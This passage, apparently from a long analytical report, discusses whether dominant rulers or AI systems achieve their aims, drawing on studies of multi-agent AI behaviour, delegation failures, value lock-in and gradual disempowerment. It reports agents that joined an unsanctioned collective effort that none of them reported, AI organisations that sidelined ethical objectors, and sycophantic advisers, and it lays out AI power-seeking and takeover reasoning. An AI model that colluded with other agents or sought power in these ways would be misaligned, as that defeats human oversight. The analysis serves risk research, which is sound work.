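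The copies resembled A and his twin. Each apparently wanted to finish its own assignment, and the assignments couldn't all succeed. Identical training had led them to pursue goals in the same way, but their goals still differed. The high rate of truces suggests that copies of some models also share a willingness to defer to people when they are in conflict. However, the setting was artificial, and copies of an AI with lasting goals of its own might have more to agree about or more to fight over.

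Copies could also come to share a goal that none of them had at the start. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when something in one copy's situation leads it to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to follow. Ideas can also spread from one agent to another. A developer who tests copies one at a time might therefore find no hidden common purpose and still see many of them misbehave at once. Anderson recommends monitoring the copies with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

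According to the AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents that had made contact with one another joined an unsanctioned collective effort in July 2026. A group can act with the strength of those who join, as long as the rest don't resist. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the effort. If the other 500 or so had actively resisted, the result might have been very different.

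The other 500 agents didn't necessarily refuse, since some may have finished running before the effort began. The 1,200 came from tens of thousands of agents running on several models, so 700 of 1,200 isn't the rate at which copies of any one model would join. To judge whether a group is unified, we would want to know how many members would help, how many would do nothing and how many would resist, and only the first number is available here.

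### When a group wants something its members would refuse

If the copies do cooperate, it seems natural to predict what they will do together from what one of them would do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction, mostly with Anthropic's Claude models, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

Shen and colleagues compared a single agent with an "AI organisation", in which agents running on the same model had different roles and worked toward a common goal. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write business proposals. They based these on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, so that the most profitable plan was likely to harm someone. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening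 reaction to infection. They ran each business task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

Every result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For proposals, the ethics score measured how well the plan fitted principles that Shen and colleagues adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. For software, it measured how much misinformation the program recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents.

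One task asked how a bank could make more money from consumer loans. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it regarded as predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and repeatedly offering to refinance their loans. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

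Single agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but this explains only part of the difference. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap in ethics scores on the business tasks fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale from 1 to 7. They also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.38 for the organisations' proposals and 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. These ratings reflect ordinary moral judgement rather than the judgement of ethics specialists.

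The records of the agents' work suggest how the gap arose. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected on ethical grounds, but the others ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them, and the organisation went on without them. This exclusion resembles the generals' expulsions, except that no agent needed a majority or stood to gain a larger share.

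Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication. These differences had little effect, but the organisations behaved more ethically, and less profitably, when fewer of their agents were told to ignore ethics.

The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the business tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and organisations both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.142. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, but these results are hard to compare because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent, and organisations of GPT-5-mini often failed at basics such as formatting their emails.

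These results weaken the case for predicting how a dominant group of AI agents would act from how its members act alone. Someone who had studied only single copies of Opus 4.1 would have expected organisations of them to be more cautious than they were. The members' dispositions still had influence in the sense defined earlier, because replacing every member with Opus 4.5 greatly changed what the organisation did on the business tasks. Its ethics score on those tasks rose by about 0.5, while a single agent's rose by only about 0.07 after the same change.

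## From orders to results: delegation, information and error

In 1958 nobody in China could stop Mao Zedong, but he still failed to get what he wanted. He launched the Great Leap Forward to raise harvests and overtake Britain in steel production. Local officials competed to report record crops, and the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share as if the reports were true, and by most estimates tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces to meet their steel targets, producing a great deal of useless metal.

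Mao could override opposition, but his orders didn't produce the results he wanted. The officials who carried them out cared about their own careers, the figures that reached him were false, and tonnes of metal were a poor measure of the industrial strength he wanted. Any of these problems can keep an agent from getting what it wants, even when no one opposes it.

### Subordinates with goals of their own

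A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another whose goals differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Economists call the second party the agent, but "subordinate" is clearer here.

Suppose A puts B in charge of the fields. A good harvest is 100 units and a bad one is 60. If B works carefully, the chance of a good harvest is 80 percent; if not, it is 40 percent. Careful work therefore adds 16 units on average, but the extra effort is as bad for B as losing 4 units. A sees only the harvest, which also depends on the weather.

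A could pay B a bonus after good harvests. Because careful work raises B's chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, the bonus has to be at least 10 units to make the effort worthwhile. A then pays an average of 8 units a year for effort that B would supply for 4 if A could watch the work.

A dominant agent can instead take 10 units from B after every bad harvest. This gives B the same reason to work carefully, and A gives up nothing. But a careful B still loses 10 units one year in five because of bad weather, and B now has a reason to hide bad harvests. A's strength lets it punish B as harshly as it likes, but doesn't help it see what B did.

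A could send an inspector, but the inspector has goals too. Large states need many layers of such people. If each of five layers passes on an order faithfully nine times in ten, the order reaches the bottom intact about 59 percent of the time.

Gans argues that the tools economists have studied for this problem are imperfect, and that the only certain way to stop a powerful subordinate from doing harm is to remove its freedom to act. A ruler who did that would have to foresee every situation himself, so he would lose most of the benefit of having subordinates.

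### What frightened people hide

A ruler can force people to cheer for him without learning what they think. Wintrobe (2012) observes in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that dictators have enormous power over their people but can't know whether those people genuinely support them.

Suppose a ruler wants to know whether 80 percent or only 40 percent of the population supports him. If people speak freely, he can easily tell. If 95 percent of his opponents claim to support him out of fear, he will hear declarations of support from 99 percent of people in the first case and 97 percent in the second. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, apparently expecting support. People in the crowd began to jeer, and within four days he had lost power and been executed by firing squad.

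Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, model a very repressive state in which neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular the ruler is. He can send out his security forces, possibly against a threat that doesn't exist, or hold them back and risk a real revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly competitive elections can help him by revealing discontent in a controlled way. A ruler who uses elections this way may want either more or less repression than Wintrobe's argument implies, depending on how easily he can build up his security forces.

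A dominant ruler has less reason to worry about a revolt, since he would defeat it. But he still needs accurate reports about harvests, factories and wars to get the results he wants, and fear distorts what his officials tell him. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's doubts. Officials who might have reported hunger in their districts now had a strong reason to keep quiet.

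*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which a ruler's decisions get worse over time. Repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. His decisions suffer, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, where better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent the decision. These examples are all disasters, so they don't show how often powerful rulers avoid this cycle.

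Information can also fail to reach a ruler even when nobody is lying. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments simplify a society so that officials can count it, tax it and plan it from a distance. The simplified picture leaves out practical knowledge that people gain by working in one place for years, such as which slope floods in spring. In the 1970s Tanzania's government moved millions of rural people into planned villages, many of them beside roads, where officials could reach them more easily. Farmers often ended up far from their fields or on soil they didn't know, and food production suffered, though drought also played a part.

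Scott thought such plans did the most damage when a confident government had the power to impose them and society was too weak to resist. A lack of opposition can then make execution worse. If farmers can refuse to move, planners learn from their refusal that something is wrong. But Scott mostly studied failures, so his book is better evidence of how large plans fail than of how often they do.

### An order that misses the wish behind it

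Now suppose B is loyal and A has accurate reports. A wants balanced meals, each made from one sack of barley and one sack of beans. One field yields 10 sacks of barley or 6 sacks of beans. A tells B to harvest as many sacks as possible.

Doing exactly what A asked, B plants barley on all 100 fields and harvests 1,000 sacks, which don't make a single meal. If B had planted 37.5 fields with barley and the rest with beans, A would have had only 750 sacks but 375 meals.

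The island may now converge in the sense defined at the start. If a storm flattens the barley, B replants it. But the island returns to the state A ordered, and A wanted a different one. Someone who took the order as proof of A's preferences would conclude that A had got its way.

A can correct this mistake next spring, because the result appears within a year and does no lasting harm. Mistakes last longer when results are slow to appear. Scott gives the example of scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where foresters from the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, to get the most timber. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The second generation, about a century later, grew much worse. Foresters can make this mistake even if they own the forest and do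 all the work themselves, because they may pursue what they can measure instead of the healthy forest they want.

Subordinates can also exploit a poor description of what their superiors want. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for each rat tail they handed in. Officials later noticed live rats without tails and discovered that people were breeding rats for the bounty. The bounty would have worked well enough if the rat catchers had wanted fewer rats, but they wanted money.

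### What happens to growth when a leader dies

Stories like these show that execution can fail, but not how much powerful rulers usually affect their countries. Comparing growth under different leaders can be misleading, because a bad economy can itself bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

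Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, which might have had economic causes, and that left 57 deaths for which they could measure the change in growth. They compared average growth per person in the five years before each death with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death.

Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they asked whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. The variance of the change was 31 percent higher than normal. From this they estimated θ, the effect on annual growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality:

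θ = σ × √((J − 1) / (T × (1 − ρ))).

Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth (0.060), J is the ratio of the variance to its normal level (1.312), T is the number of years on each side of the death (5), and ρ is the correlation in quality between a leader and the successor. If ρ is zero, θ is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is roughly the gain from replacing an average leader with one better than five out of six leaders. Over ten years, that would make the country about 16 percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

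On average, growth did not change after a leader's death, because some successors did better and others did worse. The deaths of autocrats had a clear effect, with an estimated θ of 2.1 percentage points, but Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the leader. We would expect this if power increases influence.

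Jones and Olken found no average effect in the poorest countries. They speculate that the state there may be too weak for autocrats to change much, which would be a failure of execution, but the samples are too small to establish this.

The difference between autocracies and democracies may not be reliable. *Is newer better* (2009), an early version of a paper by Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013), repeats the analysis with a later edition of the same growth statistics. Leaders' deaths in general still had a significant effect with the original timing, but the pattern across regimes reversed, with a significant effect in democracies and none in autocracies. Jones and Olken replied that their results still held with a different kind of statistical test, or when values missing from the new edition were filled in. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, add that the original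 sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed an effect.

### Which leaders made the difference

Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) remove regional trends from a country's annual growth and treat the rest as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and random noise.

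The noise in annual growth typically has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, much larger than the leader effect's standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Even over a six-year term, luck alone would make average growth vary by about 2 points.

Easterly and Pennings tested ways of estimating leaders' contributions to economic growth on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. Crediting each leader with the average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.22 points. Assuming that every leader's contribution was zero gave an error of 1.5 points. Their own method, which adjusts for growth under the country's other leaders and gives less weight to noisy records, had an error of 1.28 points.

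When they applied this method to 646 real leaders who had served at least three years, they couldn't distinguish the contributions of 602 from zero. Deng Xiaoping, who often gets the credit for China's growth after Mao, was one of the 602, because China's growth was erratic and also high under most of its other leaders. The method may underrate Deng, since it gives leaders too little credit for reforms that permanently change a country.

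Autocrats' contributions to growth seemed to vary slightly more than those of leaders in established democracies, but growth in autocracies was also much noisier, so autocrats were not overrepresented among the 44 leaders with a measurable effect. The growth figures may also be wrong. Easterly and Pennings cite research that used satellite images of lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth.

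Growth figures can show that a country's path depends on who leads it, but not that the country moved toward what the leader wanted. The leader with the most negative measurable contribution to growth was Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991. Foreign governments responded with trade sanctions that crippled the economy, and it is hard to believe that Cédras wanted that.

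Mobutu Sese Seko also measurably harmed economic growth in Zaire. But he became extremely rich and ruled for about three decades, so he may have got much of what he wanted. A ruler who cares about personal wealth, religion or military glory can succeed while the economy shrinks.

A leader's death can also bring in a successor who wants the same things but is better at getting them, so the studies can't separate the effects of leaders' preferences from the effects of their competence. If a death has no effect on growth, the leader may have been powerless, or the successor may have been similar.

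A better test would compare what a ruler publicly aimed for with what followed. China fell far short of Mao's 1958 targets. Hayato Ikeda, who became Japan's prime minister in 1960, aimed to double income within ten years, and Japan did it in about seven. Ikeda had to win elections and work with a parliament. One pair of cases proves little, and Japan was already growing fast, but the comparison shows that a leader with much less power can come closer to his goal.

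### An AI that can't trust its helper

Delegation could also limit an AI's rise to power. In Gans's jungle model, an AI that can increase its own strength may end up taking everything. Gans then asks what happens if it can't do this alone. He makes two assumptions:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** increasing power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

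Together, they mean that an AI built to make paperclips can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. That helper would have a different goal, so it would have a reason to take the paperclip AI's resources, and it would become strong enough to do so. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as humans who switch on a powerful AI.

Gans's Proposition 3 is that the paperclip AI therefore never switches the helper on. The helper would use every resource to gain more power and leave none for paperclips. Without the helper, the AI can make at least some. The paperclip AI can still safely employ research AIs, because they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. So the paperclip AI remains weak and has to get its resources by trade.

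This argument treats betrayal as certain. Suppose the AI can get 10 fields by trading and 90 with a loyal helper, but nothing if the helper betrays it. If q is the chance that the helper is loyal, switching the helper on yields 90q fields on average. An AI that wants as many fields as possible will take the risk whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. A modest chance of success is therefore enough, even if the AI hasn't solved the control problem.

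Gans's reason for A1 also supports only a weaker claim. He appeals to the benefits of specialisation. Specialists may well be faster, but an AI that improves slowly by itself could still become stronger than everyone else if nobody stops it. Gans agrees that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself directly and commit itself to its original goals. He leaves open whether it could keep those goals as it changed. An AI that made small changes and tested each one might keep its goals better than one that had to trust a separate system.

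A2 is plausible, but Proposition 3 also requires a clear line between research and gaining power. In Gans's examples, turning wood into metal for paperclips is research, while attacking buildings for their metal is gaining power. Many discoveries are harder to classify. A research AI that found a much cheaper source of energy, or a flaw in the software that runs most factories, could make the paperclip AI powerful without wanting power itself.

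The AI might also give its helper a suitable goal. Gans considers a helper whose job is to gain power, hand over the resources and then stop. He argues that, like the AI told to make a million paperclips, it could never be sure it had finished, so it might keep gathering power. This is a problem for a helper told to serve the paperclip AI. But if both simply want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, their interests don't conflict. Either would be content for the other to hold the resources, provided it would use them equally well.

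An AI could try this by copying itself, but Anthropic's experiments with conflicting assignments showed that copies can still end up working against one another. The restraint Gans describes is therefore strongest for an AI that doesn't know how to build helpers it can trust. Research that helps people control AI could weaken that restraint if an AI used the same methods on its own helpers.

### How much AI could improve execution

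AI subordinates could remove some common reasons for disobedience. Promotions, bribes and shorter working days might not motivate them, and a ruler could have all their actions recorded. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, an order might also depend on far fewer people. But copies of one model tend to act alike, so although small acts of disobedience would be less common, a ruler would have more reason to fear that many copies would disobey at once.

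AI could also give a ruler better information. Satellite images and sensors can reveal a failed harvest whatever local officials report, and an AI could compare millions of records to find false ones. It could learn some of the local knowledge that Scott's planners ignored, if the ruler let it ask farmers or run small trials. But people who know that an AI is reading their messages have even more reason to hide their opinions. And if developers train an adviser to win the ruler's approval, it may learn to tell him what he wants to hear, as frightened officials do.

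A poor description of the goal is harder to fix, and more obedient subordinates can make its effects worse. A human farm manager told to maximise sacks might quietly plant some beans because he knows people need them, while a system that follows the order literally would plant only barley, faster and on more land.

An AI could do better if it tried to work out what its principal wanted. Gans describes a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person switch it off because the person may know something it doesn't. Suppose an AI thinks its planting plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to A and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average. If A knows whether the plan is good, letting A decide is worth 6 on average, because A will stop the plan if it is bad.

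This works only if the AI wants what A wants and A can judge the plan. If A's decision were no better than a coin toss, asking would be worth −1, and the AI should drop the plan. A might be able to judge a crop well enough after one harvest, but it may not know what it wants from a forest, or from a new way of organising society, until it has lived with the result, even if the AI obeys and reports accurately.

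## How long the outcome lasts, and what happens when nobody dominates

After conquering his last rival in 221 BC, the ruler of Qin took the title of First Emperor and expected his heirs to rule China for ten thousand generations. He imposed a single script, currency and set of weights on the country. He died in 210 BC, conscripts rebelled the following year, and by 206 BC the dynasty had fallen. His rule nearly met the other conditions, but it did not meet the condition of persistence.

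Suppose five things threaten a ruler's dominance, and each has a 1 percent chance of ending it in any year. If the threats are independent, dominance lasts about 20 years on average. Removing four of the five raises the average only to 100 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million a year. So anyone who claims that AI could make dominance last for ages has to show that AI would remove almost every threat.

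### What has ended dominance, and whether AI would prevent it

Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions is so well protected that it is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could bring this about. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI systems could preserve detailed goals without losing information and pursue them for millions of years.

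Death often breaks up what a ruler has built. When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC without an adult heir, his generals fought over his empire and divided it. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which Stalin could upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI that closely imitated him. He could then have lived indefinitely, and copies of him could have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. This would solve the succession problem only if the copies stayed loyal to one another. Like A and his twin, each copy might want to be the one in charge.

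Revolt ended French rule in Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people rose in 1791 and founded independent Haiti in 1804. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. A regime that could also design its citizens might not need to watch them. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would probably approve of it, because someone would have designed them to.

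Assyria dominated the Near East until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. Outside rivals could also defeat a ruler with advanced AI, unless that ruler dominated the whole world or could defend their own territory against any attack.

Economic decline matters mostly because of rivals. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and Britain withdrew partly because the United States refused to support the falling pound. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make such a state more stable, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than they can judge which changes threaten the regime.

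Rulers also change their minds. In 1989 the Soviet army could probably have kept communist governments in power across eastern Europe, as it had in Hungary in 1956, but Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to use it. An AI with fixed goals would have made that choice only if its goals recommended it. People might also learn to fix their own goals. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to. That person would then refuse any later change to the preference.

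Some disruption comes from surprises, such as gunpowder, which weakened rulers who relied on castles. In a shorter summary of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill argues that this kind of disruption would end once people or AIs had invented every major technology possible. He also expects advanced AI to predict events much better, so powerful people would be less likely to lose control by mistake.

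### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill summarises how a power that dominated the world could use these ideas to lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that didn't. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

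Copying can protect information extremely well if the copies fail independently. Suppose an archive keeps 11 copies of a constitution, and each has a 1 percent chance of damage in any year. If the archivists compare the copies every year and repair them to match the majority, they lose the text only if at least six copies fail in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years. But if the copies are AI systems and the same flaw in training distorts all their goals, the majority is wrong and comparing the copies would not expose the error.

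Comparing each new version of the AGI with the original limits slow drift in its goals. Suppose each version moves 1 percent of the way toward the opposite goals, and inspectors accept changes of that size. If they compare each version only with the one before, 100 such changes could reverse the AGI's goals. Comparing every version with the original, and rejecting any that is more than 5 percent away, would stop the drift at 5 percent. However, this works only if the original can recognise the drift. After a century of research, later versions may use concepts that the original doesn't understand, so it might approve a harmful change or reject a necessary one.

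Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticises an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, objecting that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person while their values change greatly. Individuals change their values within a lifetime, and software stops working properly as it ages, even though people can copy it forever. Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stayed the same while the rest learned.

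Hanson's examples show that survival isn't enough to preserve goals, but no city could restore its founders from a backup and consult them. Whether an AGI could preserve its goals by using backups this way depends on how well people can understand and test those goals, and nobody has tried it for long with a system that keeps learning. Hanson also points out that even a ruler of the whole Earth might meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to saying lock-in could last "forever", but a billion years is long enough for it to matter.

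Preferences may also include a plan for revising them. Suppose A wants whatever it would want after studying farming for ten years. If A studies, changes its mind about barley and replants the fields, the outcome still follows from A's preferences. But the fields would be harder to predict, because you would have to predict what A will learn.

### Rules that last longer than their purpose

A stable institution can preserve a rule after the rule's effects have changed. In 1922 negotiators for seven American states agreed that the upper and lower basins of the Colorado River could each use 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year. They relied on measurements from unusually wet years and thought the river carried more than 16 million. Since 2000 it has carried about 12.5 million. The agreement limits how far the upper states can reduce the flow to the lower states, so the upper states may have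 to bear most of the shortage. The wording has lasted, but it no longer produces the even division the negotiators wanted.

An AGI that enforced such a rule to the letter would prevent the outcome that the people who wrote the rule wanted. An AGI allowed to reinterpret the rule might do better, but people would struggle to tell a sensible interpretation from a change in the AGI's goals.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values built into governing AI systems would stay in force while people's moral understanding developed. A government that locked in the political values of 1800, for example, would almost certainly have denied women the vote permanently.

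A group can stay in power while its preferences change. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. Under Mao it abolished private farming, but after 1978 it let families farm for themselves and later welcomed private companies. A forecast of China's economy in 1998 based on the party's aims in 1958 would have been wrong, even if the forecaster had known that the party would still be in power.

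Roman Christianity shows the reverse. In 380 the emperor Theodosius ordered his subjects to follow the Nicene creed, which holds that Christ is fully divine. The western empire collapsed within a century, and several of the kings who took its territory followed a rival doctrine. Over the next two centuries, they or their successors adopted the Nicene creed. The creed Theodosius wanted outlived the western empire because new rulers came to want it too. MacAskill therefore thinks that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime does.

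### What spreads when nobody decides

If no agent is dominant, the world may still move in a consistent direction. If competition leads it somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

His historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this. Nobody had much influence according to the test for it, because even if one band had cared twice as much about hunting, its neighbours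 would still have outnumbered it.

When nobody dominates, small differences in growth can determine which activities survive. Suppose one group puts everything it can spare into growth, while another spends some of its time on music and grows 1 percent more slowly each year. If they start out equal, the first group is 2.7 times as large after 100 years and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000, so music could almost vanish even if everyone likes it.

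If the musicians care enough about the distant future, they could avoid this by working as hard as their rivals now and playing music once they are safe. Assadi acknowledges this possibility, but it requires a time when they can stop competing without losing everything.

Competition can also change what the competitors want. Bostrom cites Hanson's 1998 model of a race to colonise space, in which settlers burn up resources they could have saved, unless a singleton prevents it. To see why in a much simpler model, suppose one kind of settler uses half of each star's resources to launch two ships and lives on the rest, while another uses everything to launch four. After ten rounds, one ship of the first kind has led to 1,024 ships and one of the second kind to about a million, so most ships belong to settlers whose only aim is to reach the next star.

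Bostrom argues that a singleton could change which traits spread. In this example, it could tax launches so heavily that settlers gained nothing by launching more than two ships. He also suggests that digital minds competing for work might lose conscious experience if it didn't help them do their jobs. The economy might then keep growing with no one left who could enjoy it.

Some features of the modern world count against these predictions. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for example, which Assadi thinks probably puts them at an economic disadvantage. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive. But Assadi warns that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People today have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes so quickly that the best practices for one period don't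 have time to displace all others before the next begins. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have much longer to eliminate less competitive practices.

### Losing influence gradually

Competition might also take influence away from people without any AI trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. People can influence companies deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but most of their influence comes from ordinary work and shopping. If AI did the work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what companies produce.

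Companies that kept people in charge of decisions might lose business to companies that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for governments to slow the process.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people control 95 percent of all income and AI systems control 5 percent. If people's income grows by 2 percent a year and the AI systems' by 20 percent, people will be 81 percent richer after 30 years but control only about 13 percent of the total. They might not notice a problem until the AI systems began to outbid them for land and energy.

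The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how companies might reach this point. The board of an automated company meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, and its competitors do the same. Every board would prefer that they all kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. The companies eventually trade mostly with one another and use up land, water and air that people need.

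It isn't obvious why shareholders would lose out. An AI that really served them could invest as much as any rival and still pay them when they asked. It could also warn them that the companies were heading for disaster and help them negotiate a way out. Keeping people alive and comfortable might take only a tiny share of such a large economy. So the argument only works if something else goes wrong. For example, small errors in the AI systems' goals might grow as boards stopped checking, or companies that ignored human needs might gain a decisive early lead.

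Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to preserve people's influence. They are right that it wouldn't remove the pressure on the designers. But if people had reliable AI advisers and still controlled the police and courts, they would have a much better chance of agreeing on limits. Whether they keep their influence depends largely on whether they agree on those limits before they lose the power to enforce them.

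### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future.

Countries might form a world government voluntarily. National elites already copy one another's policies, and international bodies could gradually gain the power to enforce decisions. For now, these bodies mostly offer or withhold benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power but refuses help to those it believes are trying to build nuclear weapons. A new ideology could also unite the world. Assadi notes that someone in the year 600 predicting who would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

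Conquest is the other route. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. If a country that already had 15 percent made a similar leap, it might reach 95 percent. A country could also pull ahead if its rivals stopped growing. If it alone could block nuclear missiles, it could conquer others without being much richer.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest political units have grown over time. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

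A strong defensive advantage would let a group live as it liked without defeating anyone. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't easily reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies so far apart that none can affect another. Long before that, according to MacAskill's summary, star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever held them first could keep them indefinitely. Each system could then have its own dominant agent, so together they would reflect many different preferences.

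Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each probability on the right is 50 percent, the chance is at least 12.5 percent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, and the formula leaves out extinction and AI takeover. It also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, which might not be true if competitors are patient, like the musicians.

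Assadi concludes that people should dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one condition will hold. They don't need great confidence in any single condition, since the bound falls below 1 percent if each probability of failure is 21 percent. But the failures may have a common cause. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a government may also be unwilling to sign treaties. If the probabilities of failure are 50, 80 and 80 percent, the bound rises to 32 percent.

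### How rival powers correct mistakes

A world with many powers has advantages that a world government might lose. Bostrom observes that if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to richer countries. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Those who remained could still watch West German television. People under a badly run singleton would have no neighbouring country to escape to or learn from, although Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it.

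Minorities also benefit from being able to move to another state. After Louis XIV banned Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants fled to places such as the Netherlands, England and Brandenburg, whose rulers welcomed them. But escape depends on other states accepting refugees. At a conference in Évian in 1938, almost every country refused to admit many more Jews from Germany and Austria.

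Competition corrects mistakes that weaken a society much better than mistakes that only make its people worse off. A state that ruins its economy or drives away skilled workers falls behind its rivals, but a practice that makes people miserable can persist if it helps their society grow, as early farming may have done. A world government could ban such a practice or impose one. Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to limit competition could itself lock in everyone's values, probably much sooner than competition would.

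### Binding agreement among many

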